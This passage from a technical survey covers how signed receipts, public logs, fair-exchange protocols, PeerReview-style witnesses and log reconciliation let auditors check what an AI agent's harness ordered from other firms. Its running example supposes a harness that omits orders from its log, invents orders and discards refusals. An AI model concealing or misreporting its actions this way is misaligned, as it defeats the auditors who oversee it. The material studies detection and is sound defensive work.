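B could also sign a false receipt, reporting "success" for the compressors it failed to save or inventing an order, and A cannot detect either from a single receipt. Figuera suggests checking for receipts from other services involved in the same action. A real purchase might also produce receipts from a bank and a delivery company, and their absence would make B's receipt suspicious. This safeguard is informal and fails if all the services collude with the operator.

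Repeating an old receipt is a subtler way to invent an event. If the hosting company resubmits B's receipt for the 12 pumps, the copy is identical and A can discard it. But B can encrypt and sign the same event again so that the receipt looks new. Figuera tells owners to count several receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, type of action, hashes and time to the nearest second. Because B writes the time itself, it could date the second receipt a minute later, and the rule would count two orders for pumps. The rule could also merge two genuine orders if they were identical, arrived within the same second and received identical replies.

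A one-time number in each order would help with both problems. Sello's receipts have no required field for one, but the agent could include it in the request, which B hashes. Two genuine orders would then always have different hashes, and A could question any receipt that repeated an earlier hash.

Finally, a harness can discard unfavourable receipts. B rejected six orders for the restricted solvent before accepting the seventh. If B signed all seven outcomes but returned them only to the harness, as in AS2, the harness could delete the six refusals and keep the acceptance. The remaining receipt would be valid and would contain no evidence of the other six. If B numbered its receipts for each customer, the number on the acceptance would show that earlier receipts were missing.

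Sello avoids this problem because B publishes the receipts itself, including those for refusals, so the harness never holds the only copy. This protection starts once the receipt is in the log. Figuera recommends that B reply to the agent immediately and publish in the background, to avoid delaying the call. If B's service crashes after replying but before publishing, the log will have no receipt for the agent's completed order.

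### Finding one receipt and finding all of them

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log, but not how many other entries have the same token reference. If 20 receipts match A's search and the log returns only 10, those 10 pass every check, and A cannot tell that any are missing.

The log's operator may leave receipts out deliberately, but a search can also miss them for innocent reasons. Many logs use a separate index for searches, and a receipt can be in the log but missing from the index. Figuera notes that Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, does not index arbitrary header fields, so it may not support searches by token reference without extra software. A may also search one log when B published in another. Sello's software for searching Rekor is therefore documented as a tool for discovering receipts, with no guarantee that it finds them all.

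One of Figuera's three remedies is an authenticated query result, in which the log signs a statement that the receipts it returned are the only matches among its first $N$ entries. If A later finds another match among those entries, the signed statement is evidence against the log's operator. But the log could sign a false statement, so A would still need a way to find the missing receipt, or a proof from the log that A could check. Sello has no such mechanism yet, though Figuera points to a draft standard from the IETF's supply-chain group that is a step toward one.

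A can also download the whole log and search it locally. A can recompute the root from the download to detect any missing entries. This removes the need to trust the log's search function, but 100 million receipts at 467 bytes each would take up about 47 gigabytes, and nearly all of them would be for other owners' agents.

The remaining option is for B to publish each receipt in several independent logs and for A to search them all. A receipt would then stay hidden only if every log that held it hid it. Sello would need a small change, because B currently submits each receipt to one log, which is named in the signed header. B would have to sign a separate copy for each log, and A would use the rule for repeated receipts to count the copies as one event.

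All three remedies can recover only receipts that B submitted to a log. If B never signed a receipt for the motors, even a complete search of every log would not find one.

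## When the other party does not sign

A receipt from firm B is useful only if B sends it. Suppose A's agent signs the order for 200 filters and B never replies. B now has a document that commits A to buying, while A has no commitment from B to sell. If the price then rises, B can ignore the order and claim that it never arrived. If the price falls, B can produce the order and demand the old price.

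Having B sign first just gives A the advantage instead. If B signs an offer of 200 filters at a fixed price, A can watch the market before deciding whether to sign. Extra rounds don't help either. B might refuse to ship until A acknowledges the receipt, but then A signs last and can withhold the acknowledgement.

Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for a solution. Two honest parties who both want the exchange must end up with each other's items, an honest party must always reach the end of the procedure, and no honest party may lose anything valuable if the other cheats.

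### Why two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other cannot meet these requirements on their own. In Pagnia and colleagues' retelling, the proof supposes that a fair procedure exists. The procedure must finish, so there is some round $n$ in which A first has enough information to hold B's signature. B doesn't trust A, so B will take part in round $n$ only if it obtained A's signature in an earlier round. But B could have stopped after that earlier round, when it had A's signature and A did not have B's, so the procedure was not fair.

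Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 with a different argument. A fair exchange always gives both parties the same verdict, "completed" or "abandoned". A procedure that guaranteed this could also solve the consensus problem, in which separate computers must agree on one value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had shown in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash.

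A known limit on delivery times would remove that obstacle, but Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that fair exchange would still be impossible without some process that everyone trusts in advance.

Even and Yacobi's proof depends on a signature arriving all at once. The protocol in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) avoids this by having the parties reveal their secrets to each other one bit at a time. If B stops just after receiving a bit, A needs about twice as much computing time as B to work out the rest. This is close to fair if both firms have similar computers, as Even and colleagues assume, but a large supplier could finish the calculation long before a small customer. Gradual exchange also takes many messages, and *Some Remarks on a Fair Exchange Protocol* (2000) considers it too cumbersome to use in practice.

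### A third party that acts only in disputes

The simplest remedy is for both firms to send their signatures to a trusted third party, which checks them and passes them on. That third party then has to handle every order.

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, reduce its work to that of a notary. The order for filters would go like this:

1. A encrypts the order with a new key, signs the encrypted text and sends it to B.
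2. B, which cannot read the order yet, signs a receipt for the encrypted text.
3. A deposits the key with the notary.
4. The notary makes the key available together with a signed confirmation. B uses the key to read the order, and A keeps the confirmation with B's receipt.

If A stops after step 2, its receipt proves nothing useful without the notary's confirmation. If B stops before step 2, it has a text it cannot read. The notary must keep the key available long enough for B to collect it. Otherwise, A could have complete evidence of an order that B could not open.

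The notary still takes part in every order. In *An Efficient Non-repudiation Protocol* (1997), Zhou and Gollmann involve it only if one party fails to get the expected evidence from the other. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1997) applies the same approach to exchanging two signatures. The approach is called "optimistic" because the third party acts only if somebody cheats or crashes.

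Their method can use verifiable escrow. A encrypts its signature so that only the third party can open it, and adds a mathematical proof that the encrypted text really contains a valid signature. B can check the proof without seeing the signature. The exchange then has three steps:

1. A sends B the order with the encrypted signature and the proof.
2. B checks the proof and returns its signed receipt.
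3. A checks the receipt and sends B its signature in readable form.

If A stops after step 2, B takes the encrypted signature and its own receipt to the third party. The third party decrypts the signature for B and makes the receipt available to A, so both firms get what they wanted. If B doesn't answer in step 2, A asks the third party to cancel. The third party records the cancellation and then refuses to decrypt the signature for B. If the third party has already decrypted it, A can no longer cancel and receives the receipt instead. Either firm can therefore end the exchange promptly and fairly without the other's help, which Asokan and colleagues describe as a key feature of the protocol.

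Other designs give the third party still less to do. Even and colleagues mention a "cancellation center", where a contract becomes binding unless one side cancels it within an agreed period. If B takes A's signature and doesn't return its own, A cancels. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* describes a judge who settles each dispute with a simple computation and keeps no record of earlier disputes. Fairness in this protocol means that if B has obtained A's signature, the probability that A obtains B's is close to 1.

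All of these designs depend on assumptions about the third party. Pagnia and colleagues name trustworthiness and availability. The firms must know what procedure the third party follows and have reason to believe it won't conspire with either of them. It must also store its records reliably and eventually answer every request. If it lost the record of A's cancellation, for example, B could still obtain A's signature after A had bought its filters elsewhere.

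Asokan's thesis, *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, distinguishes strong fairness, which holds during the exchange, from weak fairness, where a party gathers enough evidence to have any unfairness corrected in a later dispute. Weak fairness may be enough for an auditor who examines the morning's orders months later. But if A sent the order without any of these arrangements, A has no such evidence, only its own statement that B did not reply.

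### Suspicion and proof

A may have no receipt from B for several reasons. The network may have lost the order, B's service may have crashed before signing, or B may have decided not to sign. B may also have sent a receipt that got lost on the way back or that A's harness deleted. While A waits, it cannot tell whether the network is slow or B has stopped taking part. A can set a deadline for giving up, but it still won't know which of these happened when the deadline passes.

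In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov explain precisely how detecting a false statement differs from detecting a missing message. They study groups of computers that sign their messages and should follow a known procedure. A commission fault occurs when a computer sends something a correct one would not, and an omission fault occurs when it fails to send something a correct one would.

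Write $F^+$ for the facts that signed messages establish, and $F^{\pm}$ for those facts together with the facts about which messages nobody sent or received. Let $\Pi(F)$ be the set of possible histories that fit the facts $F$ and in which the observers and the suspects all followed the procedure. Then

$$\text{commission: } \Pi(F^+) = \emptyset \qquad\qquad \text{omission: } \Pi(F^+) \neq \emptyset,\ \ \Pi(F^{\pm}) = \emptyset$$

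Suppose B signs a statement that it accepted the order for filters and another that it refused the same order. B could not have signed both if it behaved correctly, so an auditor who holds the two statements can prove the fault to anyone, and nothing that arrives later can clear B. If B signs nothing, the auditor's documents are always consistent with B having behaved correctly and its receipt still being on the way. For this reason, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov conclude that there is "no self-contained proof of an omission fault". PeerReview, an accountability system that challenges silent computers to respond, likewise treats them only as suspects.

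Detecting omissions also takes more messages. In a group with at most one faulty member, the honest computers may have to send 7 messages for every original message to detect omissions, compared with 3 to detect commission faults.

Some faults cannot be detected even in principle, because they leave no sign that any honest computer can observe. Others can be detected, but the honest computers cannot identify which computer is at fault. In one of Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's examples, two computers each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which reports the sum. If the reported sum is 23, at least one of the three broke the rules, but the recipient cannot determine which.

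These results assume that every message eventually arrives, but with no known limit on how long it takes. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if communication and processing times have a known limit, observers can establish an omission in finite time and suspect the culprit permanently. The internet has no such limit, but a contract can set a deadline. If B agrees to sign a receipt within five minutes of getting an order, a late receipt is a breach whatever caused the delay. The auditor still needs evidence that the order reached B, and evidence against B's likely defence that it signed in time and A threw the receipt away.

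### Silence toward one customer

B might send receipts to every customer except A. The others would then truthfully report that B's service works well. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective silence and studies it among computers that vote on a shared list of transactions, as in a blockchain.

Suppose that up to $f$ computers may be faulty, and that one of them withholds its votes from $f$ honest ones. The rest of the group receives $f$ complaints. It would receive the same complaints if the accused computer were honest and the $f$ complainants were lying. The group cannot tell these cases apart, because nobody can observe a connection between two other computers. A rule that never convicts an honest computer therefore cannot convict the faulty computer in this case. It can convict a computer only if that computer ignores at least $f+1$ honest peers. The same limit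 applies, with $f=1$, to an auditor who hears only from A and B and thinks that either may be lying, so A's complaint cannot establish that B withheld the receipt.

Larger groups can do better. In Vigil, each computer broadcasts a signed list of the votes it received after every voting round. A link between two computers counts only if each reports having the other's vote, and a computer that claims to hold a vote may have to produce it. Every computer then draws up its own map of the links and repeatedly removes any member with fewer than

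$$n - \tau - 1$$

links, where $n$ is the size of the group and $\tau$ is the number of honest peers a member can ignore without punishment. The designers can set $\tau$ anywhere from $f$ up to just under half the group. Each computer accuses the members it has removed, and an accusation stands if more than half the group joins in.

Cheng and colleagues tested the threshold on a group of 31 computers in Beijing and Shanghai, with 12 of them corrupted and $\tau$ set to 15. The group convicted none of the corrupted computers when each ignored 15 honest ones, and all 12 when each ignored 16, as the theory predicts. An attacker can therefore ignore up to 15 peers indefinitely without being convicted.

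The majority requirement protects honest computers from being accused because of lost messages. With 2% of messages lost, a rule that needed only $f+1$ accusations would have falsely accused 91.2% of the honest computers, compared with 0.002% under the majority rule. An auditor should therefore be wary of treating a few missing receipts as evidence of misconduct.

Vigil's guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that signatures cannot be forged, the set of corrupted computers stays the same, and messages arrive within a known time. Lasting evidence for an outsider combines accusations from many rounds, and messages can be late in only a minority of those rounds. The margin also affects whether honest computers are convicted. In a test with 46 computers, unreliable links to Tokyo and $\tau$ at 20, once 20 computers were corrupted, the system wrongly convicted one honest computer under one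 attack pattern and seven under another.

This doesn't work for trade between A and B, because B's customers don't expect regular messages from one another. They could still compare complaints. If many unrelated customers reported missing receipts, B would find that harder to explain than A's complaint alone.

### A draft standard for signing on both sides

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, proposes a procedure for two organisations whose agents deal with each other. It aims to leave each firm with the other's signature, and to label the record when that fails. It has four moves:

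1. A signs a request that names B and sets out the terms. The request contains a digest of its content, a one-time number, the time and a period of validity.
2. B verifies A's identity and checks the request against fixed rules, such as a credit limit, at the point where the action would take effect.
3. B signs a statement that refers to the request by its digest. It gives the result of each rule and the outcome, for example "executed", "denied" or "escalated" to a person.
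4. Each firm signs an acknowledgement that it received the other's statement.

A party can acknowledge a statement without agreeing with it. If A thinks B applied the wrong credit limit, A can acknowledge B's statement and dispute it in a later record. Mih also recommends registering the signed statements with a transparency service.

By default, B does not act until it has verified A's signed request, which helps with omissions. A's harness could leave the order for 60 motors out of its own log, but B would hold A's signature on the order before shipping anything. The protection is weaker if B accepts unsigned requests from customers whose software cannot sign. B then makes a record alone and must mark it as having reduced assurance.

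#### Refused requests

Mih treats a refusal as a completed exchange. When B turns down the 30 gaskets, it signs "denied" and identifies the rule that the order failed, and A signs an acknowledgment. A can then no longer claim that B ignored the order, and B can use A's signature to show an auditor that its credit check worked. The six rejected solvent orders would leave six such records, which B could use to prove that A's agent kept ordering something it was not allowed to buy.

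B's statement must also include a digest of the whole set of rules in force at the time and a result (pass, fail or not evaluated) for every rule. If B reported only the favourable results, anyone with the set of rules could see that some were missing. B also could not change the credit limit later and claim the new figure had applied all along.

#### Labels for incomplete exchanges

Even and Yacobi's result still applies to Mih's procedure. B can ship the goods and never sign, or A can receive B's signed refusal and never acknowledge it. A transparency service can record the signatures that exist, but unlike the third party in Asokan and colleagues' protocol, it cannot supply the missing one. Mih instead defines three labels for a request that B has not countersigned.

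| Label | Meaning | What an auditor may infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delivery_unconfirmed` | A issued the request but could not confirm that it arrived | If A registered the request, A had signed it by that time | Whether A sent it and whether B received it |
| `counterparty_timeout` | The request arrived, but B did not countersign before it expired | B missed the deadline, if the proof of delivery is sound | Whether B crashed, refused or lost its reply, and whether it filled the order |
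| `countersign_refused` | B was reached and explicitly refused to countersign | B chose not to sign, if there is evidence of the refusal | Why B refused, and whether it filled the order |

Mih describes a registered request with one of these labels as evidence that A made the attempt. That seems too strong a claim for `delivery_unconfirmed`. A could sign an order for 500 valves, register it and never send it, and the record would look the same as if the network had lost the request.

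The timeout label is stronger, but how strong depends on who confirmed the delivery. Mih allows for a relay, a service that stores and forwards messages without reading them and issues delivery receipts. The relay must register digests of those receipts in a public log, and Mih recommends that B countersign them. B can't deny that the request arrived if it has countersigned, but if only the relay has signed, the auditor has to trust the relay.

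An auditor might confuse `countersign_refused` with "denied". A denial is B's signed decision about the order, while a refusal to countersign is a failure of the exchange and doesn't show what B decided about the order. Unless B signed something when it refused, the label is only A's account of what happened.

The proposal is at an early stage. It is an individual submission to the IETF, the current version expires on 20 January 2027, and Mih leaves the message format to a later version. Two firms could follow all four moves today and still produce records that don't match, because the same terms written in two ways have different digests. Mih reports no implementation or trial.

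### Evidence from a service that signs nothing

Most services that an agent uses will not sign receipts. If B confirms orders only on a web page, A's harness can save the page, but A could just as easily have forged the saved copy.

The encryption that protects the page does not prove to an auditor who distrusts A what B sent. Web traffic normally uses a protocol called TLS. When A connects, B's server proves its identity with a signature, and the two sides then agree on secret keys for the session. B's server uses these keys to encrypt each message and attach a short tag that shows nobody altered it. As with Basu's tool receipts, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, so A could have forged the tag.

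TLSNotary and DECO are two protocols that solve this without any change to B's server. Both bring in a verifier, who may be the auditor, and keep A from holding the complete keys until it can no longer change its evidence:

1. A and the verifier open the session with B together. They use a cryptographic technique that lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs, so each holds only a share of the keys on A's side. To B's server, this looks like an ordinary connection.
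2. A and the verifier jointly prepare the encrypted request, and B's server replies.
3. A commits to the encrypted reply, for example by giving the verifier its hash. A cannot forge a tag at this point, because it has only part of the key.
4. The verifier releases its share. A can now check the tags and read the page.
5. A shows the verifier the parts of the page that matter. It can keep other parts hidden, or prove a fact about them, such as that a total is below a limit, without revealing the figure.

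The result proves that a server with B's certificate sent this content during this session, but not that the content is true. B's reply of "accepted" for the 8 compressors would pass every check, even though B never saved the order.

If the auditor acts as the verifier, nobody else needs to vouch for the session. Often a separate notary acts as the verifier instead and signs a statement for later use. The auditor must then trust the notary not to collude with A, because together they hold the complete keys and can forge any page. In either case, the auditor also relies on the certificate authority behind B's key.

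A also decides which sessions to prove. It could bring in a notary for the solvent order that B accepted and leave out the six that B refused. A notary can't join a session after it has ended, so the method can't prove a page that the harness saved without a notary last month.

The auditor can partly solve this by asking for a new session. A would log in to B's website with the auditor as verifier and open the order history for the disputed morning. If B's records are sound, the page would list the 60 motors but not the 500 valves or the 8 compressors. The auditor would need to see A's request as well as B's reply, in case A had filtered the list. The history would cover only that account, so it would miss anything the agent ordered from B through another one.

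## Logs kept at both ends and compared

Firm B's own log of the orders it receives can also be wrong, because B might have invented an order or lost one in a crash. In mutual logging, each firm logs every message it sends or receives and gives the other signed evidence of what it has logged, so an auditor can compare the two logs without trusting either firm.

Kalayappan and Sarangi studied computer chips that combine parts designed by different organisations, which may blame one another when a chip fails. They prove that an authentic log of only the messages between different organisations' parts is enough to establish responsibility. The systems below are mostly ways of making logs authentic when the parties write them themselves.

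### Every message commits its sender to a log entry

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a general system for groups of computers that may belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of everything it receives and sends. An entry has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ such as SEND or RECV (received), and content $c_k$. Its hash is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \parallel s_k \parallel t_k \parallel H(c_k))$$

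The computer signs $s_k$ and $h_k$ together, and PeerReview calls the result an authenticator. It works like a checkpoint, but the computer issues a new one with every message and gives it to whoever receives that message. The order for 200 filters would go like this:

1. A writes a SEND entry containing the order and B's name, and computes the entry's hash.
2. A sends B the order, the entry's number, the previous hash, and its signature on the number and the new hash.
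3. B recomputes the new hash from the order it received and checks the signature. If the check fails, B discards the order.
4. B writes a RECV entry, which must include A's authenticator.
5. B returns an acknowledgment with the authenticator for its own entry, and A checks it in the same way.

An ordinary signed order proves that A issued it. The authenticator also proves that A committed to a log entry for the order, at a particular position in its log and after a particular sequence of earlier entries. B's acknowledgment gives A the same kind of evidence about B's log.

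Each computer also has witnesses, which are other computers assigned to check it. Every computer that communicates with A forwards A's authenticators to A's witnesses, which regularly request the matching part of A's log.

### How the witnesses find omissions, forks and false messages

At 09:52 A's harness sent an order for 60 motors without logging it. Under PeerReview, B would discard an order that arrived without an authenticator, a signed hash covering the order's log entry, so A would have to create the entry to buy the motors. A could delete the entry afterwards and continue the chain from the hash before it. But B would forward the authenticator to A's witnesses, and A could not give them a chain that contained both the new entries and the deleted entry's hash. A would therefore have to rewrite its log to hide the order, and a hash chain can expose a rewrite.

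A might instead fork its log. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server that has ten units of storage and promises eight to one client and five to another. Each promise looks correct to the client that receives it, and the server could keep a separate branch of its log for each client.

To detect this, a witness takes the server's authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks for every entry between them. The entries must form a single chain that includes the hashes in all the other authenticators, which is impossible if the promises are on separate branches. If the server had put both promises in one log, the chain would pass this check, but the witness would still detect the fault by replaying the log on a trusted copy of the server's program, which would never promise 13 units out of ten.

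The witness also extracts the authenticators that the server received from other computers and forwards them to those computers' witnesses. Without this step, B could help A conceal a fork by accepting A's orders and withholding A's authenticators.

In computer science, equivocation means making conflicting statements to different parties. PeerReview exposes it afterwards, but special hardware can prevent it. In *TNIC* (2025), Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues built a network card that attaches a rising counter and an authentication code to every message, so that two different messages cannot carry the same counter value. They also rebuilt PeerReview to use the card. Their design assumes that the card's manufacturer and supply chain are honest.

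PeerReview would also catch most of the false entries in A's log. B recomputes the hash from the order it received, so A cannot log an order for 20 filters while sending B an order for 200. B's refusal of the gaskets is also a message, so A has to log and acknowledge it and can't later replace it with "30 gaskets ordered".

The invented order for 500 valves is a harder case. A computer cannot invent a message from someone else, because it would need that sender's authenticator, but A can write a SEND entry for an order it never sends. A would then have no acknowledgment from B, and PeerReview requires a sender in this position to challenge the receiver through the receiver's witnesses. If A does so, the witnesses pass the order on to B. If it doesn't, the entry remains without B's signature, which should make an auditor doubt it.

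Replay could even reveal the error with the order for 8 compressors, which both firms logged as accepted. B's program failed to save the order, but a trusted copy of the program would have saved it when given the same inputs. If A later asks B for a list of its open orders, the trusted copy's reply will include the compressors and B's will not.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested a false message of this kind in ePOST, an email system in which users' computers store one another's mail. One computer stored an object on three faulty computers and then went offline. Ten seconds later another computer requested the object, and the faulty ones replied that it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and ePOST restored the object from its archive. The computer that stored the object and the one that requested it were never online at the same time, so neither could have detected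 the false reply by checking with the other.

#### Limits of replay

The witnesses' replay, like an auditor's replay of A's harness, requires a deterministic program and does not check whether the logged inputs are true. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate false input from outside the system with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Detecting the false report would require data from nearby stations or a satellite image.

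Witnesses also cannot enforce rules that are missing from the program. If B's program lets a customer request a restricted solvent seven times, both logs will contain the six refusals, but the replay will report no fault.

Firms may also be unwilling to let outsiders replay their systems. B would have to give the witnesses a copy of its ordering software and let them read a log that contains other customers' orders. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving anything that handles keys or private information out of the part that witnesses check. They add that the tamper-evident record can also be checked in other ways, such as against a written set of rules or by inspection in court. A and B could therefore exchange authenticators with every order and let an auditor compare the logs with their contract.

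### PeerReview's two guarantees

The first guarantee, completeness, covers faults that affect an honest computer, either directly or through a series of messages. After such a fault, every honest computer will eventually either hold proof against a faulty computer or suspect one permanently. Completeness also means that if a computer does not acknowledge an honest computer's message, every honest computer will suspect it for as long as it stays silent.

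The faulty computer that PeerReview identifies may not be the one that first broke a rule. If computer A breaks a rule in its dealings with computer B, and B does not report it and passes the effects on to other computers, then B is A's accomplice. PeerReview guarantees only that one of the two will be exposed or suspected.

The second guarantee, accuracy, is that no honest computer ever holds proof of misconduct against another honest computer. Such proof would require a forged signature or a replay that gave the wrong result. An honest computer can fall under suspicion when the network is slow, but it clears itself by answering the challenge. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel's *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, a forerunner of PeerReview, presents this kind of evidence as a way to resolve "he-said-she-said situations", where two computers accuse each other.

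Both guarantees assume that messages between honest computers eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying, and that nobody can escape blame by taking a new identity. Completeness also requires every computer to be honest or have at least one honest witness. If a faulty computer has only faulty witnesses, PeerReview may miss its faults, but it still won't accuse an honest computer.

Two firms can meet this condition by acting as each other's witness, provided at least one of them is honest. Larger groups need more witnesses. If a share $\varphi$ of $N$ computers may be faulty, a strict guarantee takes $\varphi N$ witnesses for each one. Haeberlen and colleagues also calculate how many are needed if the designers accept a small probability $P_f$ that some computer has only faulty witnesses:

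$$\psi = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil$$

With 1,000 computers, a tenth of them faulty, and a probability of one in a million, each computer needs 9 witnesses, compared with 100 for the strict guarantee.

### What PeerReview costs

Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead on a network file server, a video-streaming network, and ePOST. For ePOST, they replayed a day of real traffic from 25 users.

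| Measure | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty request to the file server | 0.078 ms | 1.624 ms |
| File server throughput, two witnesses per server | Full | About one third |
| Traffic per computer in ePOST, five witnesses | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

Most of the added delay came from creating and checking signatures. An extra 1.5 milliseconds matters on a fast local network, but firms trading over the internet would hardly notice it. Throughput fell to a third because each server also had to replay the logs of two others. When requests came in short bursts and the servers postponed the audits until quiet periods, throughput was almost normal. Each ePOST computer's log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or nearly 125 gigabytes a year.

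The strict guarantee requires a lot of traffic in large groups because the traffic for comparing authenticators grows with the square of the number of witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that, with a tenth of the computers faulty, ePOST could support about 130 computers on the home connections of the time. It could support more than 10,000 if the designers accepted a one-in-a-million chance that some computer has only faulty witnesses, and the same chance of missing any given fault. Haeberlen and colleagues extrapolated both figures from the small trial.

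Later designs reduce the overhead by doing less. In *CFT-Forensics*, Tang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) add accountability to groups of computers that keep identical copies of one log. They calculate that their method needs 58% less communication than PeerReview when copying new entries, even with PeerReview's mutual audits switched off. The method relies on all the computers doing the same job, so it would not suit a buyer and a seller.

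### When two logs disagree about one message

PeerReview's witnesses check whether a computer behaved correctly. A simpler protocol can establish which of two logs records a message accurately. *ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) presents one for self-driving cars, whose software components may come from different suppliers. For example, one component publishes camera images, and another subscribes to them and looks for traffic signs. If the car runs a stop sign, the supplier of the second component might want its log to show an image with no sign in it.

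Yoon and Shao call it hiding when a component leaves out a message it sent or received, falsification when it logs different data, and fabrication when it logs a message that never existed. If the sender and receiver keep ordinary logs and only one log records a stop sign, an auditor cannot tell which log is false.

ADLP requires the components to exchange signatures. The publisher $x$ signs the data $D$ together with a sequence number, and the subscriber $y$ signs the same content and returns its signature:

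$$s_x = \text{sign}_x(H(seq \parallel D)) \qquad\qquad s_y = \text{sign}_y(H(seq \parallel D))$$

Each component then enters both signatures in its log. The sequence number does the same job as the one-time number in B's receipts.

| What happened | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Publisher hides a message | The subscriber's entry has the publisher's signature |
| Subscriber hides a message | The publisher's entry has the subscriber's signature |
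| Publisher logs different data | The subscriber's entry has the publisher's signature on the real data |
| Subscriber logs different data | The publisher's signature does not match the data in the subscriber's entry |
| Either one invents a message | The entry lacks a valid signature from the other |

Yoon and Shao prove that the auditor will always find an honest component's entries and judge them valid, however many other components are dishonest. They also prove that the auditor can detect every dishonest component if none collude. Colluding components can hide or invent messages among themselves, but the auditor can detect when one of them falsifies its log of exchanges with an honest component outside the group.

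The second proof assumes that at least one component in each pair is honest. If both components left the same message out of their logs, even without colluding, the auditor would have no record of it to compare.

The protocol also has to ensure that the components exchange valid signatures. A publisher could send a real image with a meaningless signature, which the subscriber would then log. An auditor who found the bad signature couldn't tell whether the publisher had sent it or the subscriber had made it up. In Yoon and Shao's prototype, the messaging software creates the signatures, so the components can't send bad ones. Firms A and B can't impose software on each other, but B can follow PeerReview's rule and reject any order whose signature is invalid.

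A subscriber might also withhold its signature. The publisher then sends it no more data, which is an effective penalty for a component that needs 20 images a second but a much weaker one for a firm that has placed its last order. ADLP therefore does not remove the problem of fair exchange.

The signatures also help establish the order of events. If B receives A's order and then buys the parts from a manufacturer, B might want its log to show that it bought them before the order arrived. B can change its own timestamps, but they will then conflict with those in the other two logs. Yoon and Shao prove that, if the parties' clocks agree, B cannot reverse the sequence undetected unless A and the manufacturer both help. The timestamps establish only which event came first, because each party chooses the exact times it writes.

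Yoon and Shao built ADLP into the software of a one-tenth-scale car that drives itself around an indoor track. Hashing and signing a message took about 3 milliseconds, and delivery slowed by roughly twice that because both sides sign. Average processor use rose from 83.2% with ordinary logging to 88.7% with ADLP, and the logs grew 1.1% faster. They measured only this overhead and did not test any dishonest components, so only the proofs support the claims about detection.

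Those proofs also assume a trusted logger that safely stores every entry a component submits. A and B would each keep their own log, so they would need PeerReview's authenticators or outside checkpoints to prevent later changes.

### Devices that collect proofs from each other

Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, give this job to a trusted outsider called a log notary, which might be a regulator or a device's manufacturer. Their scheme is for large numbers of small devices, such as smart locks and factory machines, that may connect to the notary only now and then. With firms A and B in place of the devices, it would work like this:

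1. A logs its order, sends the entry's hash and time to the notary, and sends the whole entry to B.
2. At the end of each hour, the notary builds a hash tree from all the entries A submitted and publishes the root.
3. B asks the notary for a log receipt, which is a proof that A's entry is in the tree.

Firm B submits its own entry for the same order, and firm A collects a receipt for that entry. Each firm can then prove what the other logged, even if the other later deletes its entire log. The notary sees only hashes and times, so it does not learn what A bought. B sees A's whole entry immediately and can object if it lists 20 filters instead of 200.

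The receipts also help to detect omissions. If A never submits the order for motors to its log, B's request for a receipt will fail and B will know that the order is missing. But the missing receipt does not prove to an auditor that A placed the order, so B still needs A's signature.

Koisser and Sadeghi mainly want to protect entries from someone who takes over a device later. As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the device erases old values as it goes. This protects the entries made before the takeover, including those still waiting to be sent, but not later ones.

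The notary can also help show which part of the log was changed. It divides each hour into 4,096 slices of just under a second, and for each slice it keeps 16 bits taken from secret positions in that part of the tree. An auditor who suspects tampering recomputes the tree from the device's current log, and the notary reports which slices no longer match. An altered slice has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching by luck.

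This takes about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, however many entries the device makes. A million devices would need about 66 terabytes a year. In a test of the tree calculations, without real devices or a network, one server with 64 processor cores handled about 700,000 entries a second. Storage and computing power seem unlikely to be the main obstacle, but both firms have to trust the notary, a requirement that PeerReview avoids.

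### Reconciling 1,000 orders with 1,003

After a month of trading, an auditor compares the two firms' order logs. Firm A's log has 1,000 orders and firm B's has 1,003. The auditor matches the orders by identifier in both directions and finds 990 in both logs, 10 only in A's and 13 only in B's. The amounts differ for 4 of the 990.

The auditor should first look for harmless causes of a mismatch. If A logged an order just before midnight on the last day of the month and B logged it just after, the order will appear only in A's log for that month. A mistyped identifier will create two mismatches, one in each log. The figures here count only the mismatches that remain after these checks.

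The auditor then asks both firms for signatures. A has receipts from B for 7 of the 10 orders that only A logged, and B has A's signature on 12 of the 13 orders that only B logged.

| Orders | Logged by | Signature from the other firm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 986 | Both, same amount | Not needed | The logs agree |
| 4 | Both, different amounts | Depends on the digests | See below |
| 7 | A only | B's receipt | B received the order and left it out |
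| 3 | A only | None | Undecided |
| 12 | B only | A's signed order | A sent the order and left it out |
| 1 | B only | None | Undecided |

A signature is useful here only as evidence against the firm that made it. B's 7 receipts show that B's log is incomplete, because B acknowledged orders that it did not log. A's 12 signatures show the same about A's log. Neither set shows whether the omissions were deliberate, since a crash would leave the same evidence.

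A's own signature on each of the 3 undecided orders would not help decide them, because A could have signed them that morning. A may have invented the orders, as it did with the valves, the network may have lost them, or B may have received them without logging or acknowledging them. The single undecided order in B's log could be B's invention, an order that an employee of A placed by telephone, or an unsigned request that B should have rejected.

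The two firms' totals differ by 3, which would look minor to someone who compared only the totals. The signatures establish 19 omissions and leave 4 orders undecided.

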